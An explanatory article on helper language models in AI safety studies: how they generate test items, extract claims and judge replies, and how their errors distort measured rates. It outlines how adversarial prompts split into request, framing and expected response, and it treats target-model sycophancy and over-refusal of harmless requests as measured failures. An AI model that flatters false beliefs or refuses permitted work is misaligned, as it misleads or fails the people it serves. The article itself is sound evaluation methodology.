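# Helper language models in AI safety research: how reliably they generate test data and extract information

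## What helper models do in a safety study

AI safety research studies how AI systems behave and how they fail. Much of the work consists of tests in which researchers send many prompts to a language model (a program that reads text and produces text in response) and record its replies. A second language model now often writes the prompts and reads the replies. The model under study is the target model, and a model that researchers use to study it is a helper model.

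Helpers have a few recurring roles. A generator writes new test material, such as prompts, scenarios or a simulated user's messages, and other helpers rewrite or translate it. An extractor pulls a specified part or fact from a text, and a judge labels or scores the target's output. One study may need all of them. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used helpers to draft test scenarios, criticise and revise them, play the user, audit the conversations and score the result.

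### One study from end to end

Suppose researchers want to know whether a target model flatters users who hold false beliefs, which the field calls sycophancy. They start from the myth that Albert Einstein failed maths at school, which *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also uses as a sample item.

The generator is instructed to write one message from a user who believes the myth that Einstein failed maths and has a personal reason to care whether it is true. A correct output is a message from a student who has just failed a maths exam and takes comfort in the thought that Einstein failed too. The message has to state the false belief and be something a real student could have written.

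A translator model then puts the message into German so the researchers can compare languages. A correct translation keeps the same student and the same belief, held with the same confidence, and adds nothing.

The target model then replies. It may go along with the myth, correct it kindly, or offer study tips without mentioning Einstein. All of these replies are data, and so is a refusal, because the study measures the target's behaviour. If a helper model refused in the same way, the study would only lose an item.

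The extractor has to return any claims about Einstein that the reply contains. Researchers usually specify the form of the answer in a schema, which lists named fields and describes each one. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) compares the schema to the coding sheet of a manual study. The helper fills in the fields as JSON, a text format that a script can turn into a table row. The correct output is the sentence that mentions Einstein, or "null", the marker for an empty field, if the reply contains only study tips.

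The last helper model is the judge. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), it labels each reply as adopting the user's premise, rejecting it, or doing neither. The third label covers refusals and neutral, evasive or off-topic replies, so a reply that only offers study tips would get it.

Each helper can fail in the same four ways, though the failures look different from step to step.

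| Helper | Refusal | Over-answer | Malformed output | Plausible but wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | A statement that it will not write misinformation | A correction of the Einstein myth, with no student in it | Five messages in place of one | A student whose belief about Einstein is true |
| Translator | A statement that it will not spread a false claim | A reply to the student, in German | The German message with notes and two alternatives attached | A German message in which the student only asks whether Einstein failed |
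| Extractor | A statement that it cannot repeat a falsehood | Advice to the student, or a claim about Einstein when the reply made none | A paragraph where the script expects JSON | The student's sentence about Einstein, returned as the target's |
| Judge | A statement that it will not rate a person's beliefs | Its own correction of the myth, or "adopts" for a reply that took no position | "Mostly adopts", a label outside the three | "Adopts" for a reply that comforts the student and corrects the myth |

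### Two forms of over-answering, and errors that look like results

The table's column on over-answering covers two mistakes. The first occurs when the text a helper should translate or search contains a question or a plea, and the helper responds to that instead of doing the task. The second occurs when the helper does the task but fills a slot that should be empty. For example, if the target gave only study tips and an extractor returns "Einstein failed maths", the extractor has invented a statement, and a later judge will score the target for it.

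*Beyond Facts* (2025) reports that when a task referred to material missing from the input, models tended to assume the material was there and then judge how well a response summarised an article, instead of how well it answered a query. Some models made up the missing article, in some cases saying it was hypothetical before continuing.

Extraction benchmarks have started to score invented values separately from missed ones. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of complex structured extraction, counts an omission when the helper leaves out a value that the source contains, and a hallucination when it supplies a value for a field that should be null. A different benchmark for business documents, also named *ExtractBench* (2026), gives credit for a correct null. Without that credit, a helper could guess without lowering its score. Under this benchmark's scoring, an invented value lowers both precision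 (the share of returned values that are correct) and recall (the share of true values that the helper finds).

Malformed output is the easiest failure to catch because a script can detect it. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, counted a response as unusable if it would not parse, had the wrong structure, or carried a label outside the permitted set. When nine models classified political texts one at a time, 95 of 147,825 outputs (0.064%) were unusable. But the rate depends heavily on the set-up. When Hilbig put ten items into each prompt to save time, one model gave unusable responses for 72% of the items in one task. Yield, the share of calls to a helper that give a usable item, can therefore be very low on one task even when the average is high.

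A plausible but wrong output passes every such check, and only someone who knows the subject will notice the error. Suppose a generator is meant to write a student with a false belief, and it writes one who believes Einstein once failed an entrance exam. That belief is true. At sixteen, Einstein failed the general part of the entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic, though he did well in mathematics. A target model that agrees with the student is accurate, but the study will record its answer as sycophantic.

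Such errors are common enough to matter. In *YourBench* (2025), a system for generating test questions from documents, human reviewers found about 85% of the questions valid after automatic filtering. Translation errors were less common in *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), where four bilingual annotators audited 360 items from Korean speech benchmarks and found them in 2.8%. *PersistBench* (2026) compared a judge model's sycophancy verdicts with human ones on 50 samples. The two agreed on pass or fail in 78% of cases, and the published figures imply that the judge failed five acceptable replies and passed six bad ones. The sample is small, but all eleven of those verdicts would have been counted in the results like any others.

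One remedy is to have an expert check the generator's output. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a small model turn competition problems into theorems that were false but looked true. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then reviewed them all, refined the wording and removed the meaningless or obvious ones. Of more than 600 source problems, 504 ended up in the benchmark.

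### The parts of an adversarial prompt

Many safety tests are adversarial: the prompt is designed to get the target to do something its developers trained it to avoid. Researchers often split such a prompt into attack components, which are the underlying request, the framing around it (such as a claimed profession or a story), and the expected response (a description of what a complying reply would contain).

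*PARROT* (2025) illustrates the split between request, framing and expected response with harmless material. The target answers 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, with identical settings. The second time, the prompt also includes a confident claim from a supposed authority, such as an experienced physician, that a particular wrong option is right. The question is the request, the authority's claim is the framing, and the expected response from a target that gives way is the letter of that wrong option. Only the framing changes, so any systematic difference between the two runs comes from it.

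The same logic lets researchers measure how much each addition to a prompt changes the error rate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for a warmer tone. On plain questions, the warm versions' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user expressed emotion as well.

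Helper models can also write harmless requests that sound alarming. *aiXamine* (2025) describes two test sets built this way to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For OKTest, GPT-4 wrote questions using a list of more than 1,000 harmful-sounding words, and people checked that the questions were harmless. For OR-Bench, one model wrote toxic seed prompts and rewrote each into five safe ones, and a panel of three other models voted on whether the results were safe.

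The expected response matters most to the judge, which otherwise has no standard for telling compliance from a long reply that merely stays on topic. When the components are mixed together in one text, an extractor has to separate them. Because that text consists largely of instructions addressed to a language model, the extractor could easily refuse or over-answer.

### How helpers came into use

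People used to write most adversarial tests by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that this was expensive and limited the number and variety of failures that testers found. (Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults.) They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, to generate test questions for a chatbot that was also based on Gopher. From a one-line prompt that opened a numbered list of questions to ask someone, the generator produced half a million distinct questions. By comparison, Anthropic's human red-teaming effort, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), released 38,961 attacks.

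Perez and colleagues checked only the form of the generated questions. They kept an item if it contained a question mark and cut any text after the first one. A smaller Gopher model, which they had trained on human-labelled dialogues, then classified each of the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. For other harms, a fixed text pattern was enough. For example, in reply to 100,000 questions about phone numbers, the chatbot gave out something in the form of a phone number 3,206 times.

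This work already showed two weaknesses of generators. When Perez and colleagues trained the generator to provoke offensive replies, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions ended up containing the same word. When they asked for groups of people whom the chatbot might treat unfairly, the list included "people who like brunch" and "Gnomes". They recommended using the method to find possible biases for manual review. Helper refusal was hardly an issue because Gopher was a plain pretrained model that continued text and had not been trained, as assistants are, to decline requests.

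Other work from 2022, on model-written evaluations, used language models to write questions that test a model's tendencies, such as sycophancy. In one format associated with that work and still in use, the user states an opinion and asks the model to agree. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses this format in 4,950 prompts, given to 13 models playing 275 different characters. This produces about 17.7 million replies, and the paper rules out human scoring because of the cost. It used keyword and pattern matching instead of a judge model. Such matching is an option when the question is as narrow as whether a reply agrees.

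Researchers also had to consider their own exposure to harmful text. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teamers carry a heavier burden than content moderators in one respect, because they have to play the malicious person as well as read the result. They cite reports of intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and moral injury (the guilt that follows from acting against one's own values), though *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects. A generator takes over the role-play but not the reading, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) warns that people who review automated red-teaming output face exposure similar to that of manual red-teamers.

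### Why the helper is often a small or old model

A helper may run hundreds of thousands of times in one study, so price matters. Hilbig's 16,425 classifications cost about $4 with OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano and would have cost about $71 with the flagship gpt-5.5. The flagship performed modestly better, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.660 compared with 0.632.

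Researchers have other reasons to choose open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. They can run these models locally, without sending the text to an outside company. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) cites European data-protection law as a reason to do so, and *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters because larger ones would hardly fit inside a secure computing environment. Hilbig ran five local models on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The best of them matched or beat the best commercial model on 9 of 34 tasks, and trailed it by 0.015 F1 on average and by about 0.05 on the most complex tasks.

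Downloaded weights also stay the same, while a company can change the model behind an online service without changing the name. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) fixed the random seed and temperature, which control random variation in a model's output, for its local models but generally could not do so for the proprietary ones. Pulipaka and colleagues chose an open-weight judge and an open-weight simulated user for FIGS and released both in a packaged software environment, so that later users can score new targets with the same setup. The drawback is that a team that wants its results to stay comparable will keep using a helper after better ones have appeared.

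Researchers call such helpers "weaker", which can mean smaller, older or less trained to follow instructions, and these properties may not be equally harmful. When Perez and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter generator, 4.3% of its questions drew offensive replies, against 3.7% for a model forty times its size, and the small model's questions were more varied. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) gave models a harder task, writing commonsense questions with one clearly better answer, and counted a question as valid when human raters picked the answer the model had intended. About 46% of Llama 2 70B's questions were valid, compared with 10% of BLOOM-7B's. The two models differ in age and training as well as size, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Models that answered the original human-written questions well also tended to write more valid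 ones, which suggests that researchers could screen a prospective generator by first testing it on existing questions. This is only a rough guide, since Hilbig found that a model with a lower average score can still be the best choice for a particular task.

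## How helper errors change the measured result

Most safety studies report a rate, such as the share of tests in which the target model complied with a request it should have declined. Helper errors can raise or lower that rate. A judge that flags harmless replies makes the target look worse, while a generator that refuses to write the most severe scenarios can make it look better. Statisticians developed most of the relevant formulas for medical tests and incomplete surveys, and researchers have recently adapted several to language models.

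### Wrong labels

Let θ be the true rate, meaning the share of the target's replies that really are failures, and let p be the observed rate, meaning the share that the judge flags. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged. The flagged replies are a mixture of real failures and acceptable replies flagged by mistake:

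p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Suppose a hypothetical judge catches 90% of failures (Se = 0.90) and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies (Sp = 0.95). If the target truly fails 20% of tests, then in every 100 replies the judge flags 18 of the 20 failures and 4 of the 80 acceptable replies, so the measured failure rate is 22%, close to the true rate. If the target truly fails 2% of tests, the judge flags an average of 1.8 failures and 4.9 acceptable replies per 100, so the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

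Missed failures lower the observed failure rate, and false alarms raise it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true failure rate at which the two errors cancel: θ = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)), where Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below θ and too low when it is above. For the invented judge, θ is one third. A target with good safety training will often fail far less than a third of its tests, so this judge would overstate its failure rate.

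Precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures, equals Se × θ / p. For the invented judge it is 82% when the true rate is 20%, but only 27% when the true rate is 2%, because most replies are acceptable and false alarms outnumber correct flags. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that take audio input, had people and a judge model label the same 500 replies. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 replies that people considered unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they considered safe, a precision of 81%. With the same error rates and a true rate of 5%, the judge's precision would be only 27%. A precision figure from one study therefore doesn't apply to another with a different true rate.

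*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, corrects the reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. The result equals the judge's sensitivity times the true rate (Se × θ), so the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures that the judge missed. For the invented judge, it lowers the reported 22% to 18%, which is below the true rate of 20%. The audit's data can't be used to estimate how many failures were missed, because its human labellers saw only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged.

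Correcting both errors requires sensitivity and specificity. Multiplying out the first formula gives p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the invented judge, the corrected rate is (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.20, which matches the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges.

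In practice, researchers have to estimate Se and Sp from a gold set (items that people have labelled), so a confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both. If N is the number of replies that only the judge labelled, and the gold set contains n₁ real failures and n₀ acceptable replies, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately:

[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

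Suppose the hypothetical judge labels 10,000 replies and people label another 300, of which 60 are failures. The corrected 95% interval is 20% plus or minus 3.3 percentage points. The uncorrected interval would be 22% plus or minus 0.8 points, which looks more precise but excludes the true rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a judge of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

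### When the correction fails

The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. If J is small, the judge flags failures hardly more often than acceptable replies. With Se = 0.55 and Sp = 0.50, for example, the observed rate rises only from 50% to 55% as the true rate goes from 0% to 100%, so a sampling error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 20 points in the corrected rate. The correction can also give impossible rates. If the judge with Sp = 0.95 flagged 4% of replies, below its expected false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected rate would be −1.2%.

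A worse problem is that the judge's error rates may differ between target models. Suppose two targets both truly fail 20% of tests, but the second writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.85. The observed failure rate is then 22% for the first target and 30% for the second. If researchers correct both with the first target's error rates, they get 20% and 29.4%. The correction widens the false gap from 8 points to 9.4 because it divides the gap by J, which is less than 1.

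Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this in real data: two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge built on Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

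Measuring J separately for each target would have flagged the problem here, but that check isn't always enough. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the same judge's J didn't differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

Claims about defences depend on the same assumption. *SARSteer* argues that its judge flags too many replies, so the measured benefit of its safeguard is, if anything, understated. This is right if the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without the safeguard, because the measured benefit is then the true benefit shrunk by the factor J. But a safeguard changes how the target writes, and the judge's false alarms came from safe replies on alarming topics. If the safeguard led the target to write more or fewer such replies, the argument would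 no longer hold.

### Refusals as missing data

When a helper model refuses to write a test item, the item is lost before anyone can label it. In an invented example, researchers plan 400 mild scenarios and 100 severe ones. The helper refuses to write 2% of the mild scenarios and 60% of the severe ones, and the target model fails 5% of mild tests and 30% of severe tests. Failure counts calculated from these rates are expected values, so they need not be whole numbers.

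| | Mild | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned scenarios | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Refused by the generator | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Delivered to the target | 392 | 40 | 432 |
| Target failures among delivered items | 19.6 | 12 | 31.6 |

If the generator had written all 500 tests, the target would have failed 50 of them, or 10%. Among the 432 tests the generator delivered, the target fails 31.6, or 7.3%. If a script counts the 68 refused scenarios as passes, the failure rate falls to 31.6 of 500, or 6.3%.

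Refusals can also reverse a comparison between two targets. Suppose a second target fails 8% of mild tests and 15% of severe ones. Over the planned mix, it is slightly safer than the first, failing 9.4% of tests against 10%. On the delivered tests it looks worse, at 8.6% against 7.3%, because the generator refused to write most of the severe tests, on which the second target does better than the first.

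Researchers must also choose whether to score a target model's refusals or discard them. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice in bias audits, which often discard refusals. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two targets refused none. With refusals discarded, a Mistral judge flagged replies about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as replies about Americans. When refusals were included, the ratio fell to 3.78 because the judge rated nearly all of them as unbiased. Including them therefore made North Koreans look better treated, although Llama refused more prompts about them.

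Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias rate among completed replies. Text matching can miss refusals, however. In a second dataset, the original pattern didn't match 20 refusals that wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and missing them would have lowered the ratio of refusal rates between the groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

### Reweighting and worst-case bounds

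When a generator refuses, researchers know how many scenarios of each category they planned, so they can measure the failure rate within each category and combine the rates in the planned proportions: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. This is the same as weighting each delivered scenario by one divided by its chance of delivery, a method called inverse probability weighting. A severe scenario then counts as 2.5 scenarios and a mild one as 1.02. The result is less certain because it depends heavily on only 40 severe scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as random samples, the 95% margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if the generator had refused nothing.

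Reweighting works if the refused and delivered scenarios within a category would have produced the same failure rate. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random* defines this to mean that the chance a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself, given the observed data. Otherwise, ordinary weighting can give a biased answer.

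Suppose half of the severe scenarios are graphic, with a failure rate of 50%, and half are restrained, with a rate of 10%, so the average is still 30%. If the generator refuses all 50 graphic scenarios and 10 restrained ones, only restrained scenarios reach the target. The reweighted rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%, below the true 10%. Helpers do refuse tasks because of their content. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), for example, models asked to edit human-written texts refused some that contained hate speech or other offensive content.

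Researchers can avoid assumptions about the missing items by calculating worst-case bounds. In the original example, if the target would have passed all 68 refused tests, its failure rate is 31.6/500, or 6.3%. If it would have failed them all, the rate is 99.6/500, or 19.9%. The gap between the bounds equals the share of tests that are missing, 13.6%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that no method can narrow such bounds without further information or assumptions.

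Some statisticians find bounds this wide of little use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried them on surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, responds to this kind of complaint by arguing that exact estimates often rest on assumptions researchers can't defend. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a way to show the trade-off, in which researchers start with the bounds, then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows them.

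In the generator example, a researcher might assume that the refused scenarios in each category are at least as hard for the target as the delivered ones. That assumption narrows the bounds to between 10% and 19.9%, but it is debatable. The target may have had safety training similar to the generator's, so it might refuse in the same scenarios. It would then pass the test in those scenarios, and the true rate would be nearer 6.3%.

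A less strict check fills in the missing values to see whether the conclusion changes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals and unparseable answers from its main analysis, then reruns the analysis with each of them replaced by the most common answer to that item. This is easy to do, but it tests only the case where the missing answers match the majority.

### Items that have become answers

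Over-answering distorts the measured result without reducing the number of items. If the target receives a correction of the Einstein myth instead of the student's message, it has no false belief to go along with, and the judge will probably record a pass.

Let c be the share of delivered items that have become answers, f the target's failure rate on genuine items, and g the rate at which the judge records a failure on the others. Ignoring other labelling errors, the observed rate is:

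p = (1 − c) × f + c × g

If the target never fails on faulty items (g = 0), the measured failure rate is too low. Suppose 15% of items are faulty (c) and the target fails on 20% of genuine items (f). The measured rate is then 17%. Differences between targets also shrink by 15%, so a study would need about 38% more items (1/0.85²) to detect them as reliably. Helper errors can also raise the measured rate. If a helper has answered a harmful request and the target then summarises or polishes that answer, a judge may count the reply as a failure more often than it would for a genuine item.

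If g, the rate measured on contaminated items, is close to zero and a manual check has established c, the share of items that are contaminated, researchers can divide the observed rate by 1 − c. Deleting the contaminated items is safer because it requires no assumption about g, but it creates missing data. If the helper mostly over-answered severe items, deletion leaves too few of them in the test set, as would happen if the helper had refused them.

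An extractor that invents claims adds false failures. Suppose 60% of the target's replies to the Einstein messages contain no claim about him, the extractor invents one in 10% of those replies, and the judge flags 90% of the inventions as sycophantic. This adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.4 percentage points, to the observed rate. The extractor lowers the specificity of the whole measurement even if the judge correctly labels every text it receives.

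### Errors through a chain of helpers

When several helpers work in sequence, their yields multiply. Suppose the generator delivers 86.4% of the planned scenarios, as in the earlier example. A translator then returns usable output for 97% of those, the extractor for 95% of what remains, and the judge for 98% of what remains after that. The final yield is 78%, or about 390 of the 500 planned scenarios.

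This multiplication is exact only if each yield describes the items that reached that step. Yields measured separately, on other material, can give the wrong total when helpers fail for a shared reason. Suppose 20% of the planned scenarios are severe and the rest are mild, and the generator and the translator each refuse 2% of mild scenarios and 60% of severe ones. Each has a yield of 86.4% on the planned mix, so multiplying the two predicts a combined yield of 74.6%. If their refusals are otherwise unrelated, the actual yield is 80%, because many scenarios that the translator would have refused never reach it. Although this yield is higher than predicted, severe scenarios make up only 4% of the remaining scenarios.

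The success rates of chained helpers also multiply. If the extractor returns the relevant passage for 92% of real failures, and the judge flags 90% of the passages it receives, the chain catches only about 83% of failures, assuming that a missed passage always counts as a pass. A researcher who corrects the result using the judge's own sensitivity of 0.90 will underestimate the failure rate. For a true rate of 20% and an overall specificity of 0.95, the corrected figure would be 18.3%. To measure the error of the whole chain, people have to label the target's original replies, not the extracted passages.

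Researchers often use two judges to catch each other's mistakes, which helps less when the mistakes have the same cause. Let e be the error rate of each judge on acceptable replies and r the correlation between their errors. The chance that both wrongly flag the same acceptable reply is:

e² + r × e × (1 − e)

If two judges are each wrong on 5% of acceptable replies and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of those replies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on 2.6%, about ten times as many.

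In an example from Fiedler, two judges both did much worse on Gemma 3's biology answers than on Qwen's. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Both judges' raw labels put the wrong model ahead, so their agreement would have supported a false conclusion. Kashif and colleagues similarly conclude that no combination of the seven scoring methods in their study can detect that a target refuses one group more often than another, because each method scores a single reply at a time.

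### Combining a small gold set with many machine labels

People can label a small gold set accurately, but the small sample leaves a wide margin of error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use human and machine labels together. The judge labels a large number of replies and also labels the gold set. The gap between its labels and the human ones on the gold set is an estimate of its bias, which researchers subtract from the large-sample result:

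estimate = (judge's average on the N machine-labelled replies) − (average of judge's label minus human label on the n gold replies)

A label is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N), where V₁ is the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the human label, and V₂ is the variance of the judge's labels. Because N is large, the interval's width depends mostly on how often the judge and the humans disagree.

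In the earlier invented example, the judge labels 10,000 replies and people also label a gold set of 300. The judge flags 22% of the large sample. In the gold set, people find 60 failures, while the judge flags 66 replies, of which 54 are failures and 12 are acceptable. The judge therefore overstates the gold set's failure rate by 2 percentage points (22% instead of 20%). Subtracting those 2 points from the large-sample result gives an estimate of 20%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The 300 human labels alone would also give 20%, but with a margin of 4.5 points. Reducing that margin to 2.9 points without the judge would take about 740 human labels.

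The method can do worse than human labels alone if the judge is poor or, as in the table below, if failures are rare. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, which sets how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = (human average on the gold set) + λ × (judge's average on the N replies − judge's average on the gold set)

With λ = 0 the estimate does not use the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the original prediction-powered estimate. *PPI++* sets λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. The table applies large-sample formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the invented judge, using the best value of λ for PPI++.

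| 95% margin, in percentage points | True rate 20% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | ±4.5 | ±1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.3 | ±3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.9 | ±2.5 |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 | ±1.4 |

At a true rate of 2%, both the Rogan–Gladen correction and plain prediction-powered inference are less precise than ignoring the judge, and even PPI++ gains little. These margins are rough because a gold set of 300 would contain only about six failures. Lee and colleagues derive when a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction beats the same number of human labels used alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even at the most favourable true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, met the conditions, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

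Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. This favors prediction-powered inference when the gold set is a random sample of the replies under study, but researchers often add extra failures because failures are rare. Suppose half of the gold set are failures while the true rate in the study is 20%. The invented judge now flags 47.5% of the gold set against a human rate of 50%, so its bias appears to be −2.5 points. Plain prediction-powered inference then estimates a failure rate of 24.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 20%, because adding failures to the gold set doesn't change the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

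This is why Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen. For comparisons between targets, where the judge's sensitivity and specificity may well change, Fiedler instead favours PPI++ with a separate gold set for each target. In the biology comparison, this method put the right model ahead, but with the Mistral judge it estimated a lead of 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. The better choice depends on whether the true rate or the judge's error rates are more likely to differ between the gold set and the study.

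Prediction-powered inference also requires the judge's labels to be independent of the gold set. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that training a model on the same data used for the correction makes the model's errors look smaller than they are and the intervals too narrow. Adjusting a judge's prompt until it agrees with the gold labels could have the same effect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for deciding how many items people should label, taking the judge into account.

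None of these methods can recover scenarios that the generator refused to write, because a gold set drawn from delivered items doesn't include them. Suppose the invented judge labels the 432 delivered items from the refusal example. The target's true failure rate on those items is 7.3%, but false alarms raise the observed rate to 11.2%. That happens to be close to the 10% that the full plan would have given, because the refusals lower the rate and the false alarms raise it. Correcting only the labels gives 7.3%, which is further from 10% than the uncorrected rate. Correcting the labels within each category and then reweighting to the planned mix gives 10%, if the refused scenarios resemble the delivered ones in their category.

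## Experiments on helpers that answer the text they should process

When a helper model answers a text it should only edit or translate, the item stays in the study but no longer tests what the researchers intended. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, measured how often models make this mistake. Their benchmark, DIM-Bench, contains 2,000 items in which a model has to process a text that looks like an instruction.

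### How DIM-Bench works

Each item combines one of four tasks with one of five kinds of input. The tasks are rewriting, proofreading, translation and style transfer (changing the tone of a text). The inputs are multiple-choice reasoning questions, requests for code, mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from a test of social bias, and story summaries that end with a question about the plot. Each of the 20 combinations has 100 items.

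Hwang and colleagues ran each of six models from 2024 once. The prompt labelled its two parts "Instruction:" and "Input:", which clearly marked where the text began. The models also received a general instruction to give concise output without explanation, which may have encouraged short answers.

GPT-4o then judged each output by answering two or three yes-or-no questions about it. For a reasoning question translated into French, it checked whether the output was in French, whether it was still a multiple-choice question, and whether any options were missing. An output had to pass every check.

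In one published failure, GPT-4o was supposed to correct the grammar of a request for a JavaScript function that turns a date such as 20210320 into 03/20/2021. The correct output is the same request with small repairs, such as adding a missing "a". GPT-4o instead wrote the function and added a line to test it. For code inputs, the judge checks whether the output is still a request for code and whether it contains anything the original lacked. This output fails both checks. A researcher assembling a set of coding requests would get a finished program instead of a request, leaving the target model nothing to do.

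The judge's questions are mostly about form, so a poor translation that kept all its options could pass, and a helper that dropped a question without answering it would fail. For the story questions, Hwang and colleagues therefore read the failures and found that most were answers. They also compared input and output lengths, since an edited or translated text should be about as long as the original. The story inputs averaged 744 to 905 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the task, while most outputs had fewer than 200.

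### Which inputs and models failed most

The table shows the percentage of outputs that passed, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Story questions | Bias questions | Reasoning | Code requests | Mathematics | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 5 | 13 | 24 | 39 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 29 | 47 | 64 | 81 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 19 | 65 | 66 | 79 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | 10 | 38 | 73 | 73 | 43 |
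| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 39 | 73 | 74 | 89 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 24 | 61 | 67 | 82 | 47 |
| Mean | 5.1 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 61.2 | 73.8 | 42.0 |

Hwang and colleagues attribute the lowest scores to inputs phrased as questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because many mathematics problems are also questions, and the models processed about three quarters of the mathematics problems correctly. Bias and reasoning items are both short multiple-choice questions, yet their scores differ by more than 28 points.

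Hwang and colleagues also report that weaker models tend to be more vulnerable. The two Llama models fit this pattern. When rewriting code requests, the 8B model passed 43% of the time and the 70B model 85%. But Qwen 2.5 7B, which is slightly smaller than the 8B Llama, did about as well overall as the 70B model. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the larger GPT-4o in 16 of the 20 combinations, tied in three and scored lower in one. The margin of error for a single combination is up to 10 percentage points, but GPT-4o-mini's overall lead of 8.5 points over 2,000 items is too large to be sampling error.

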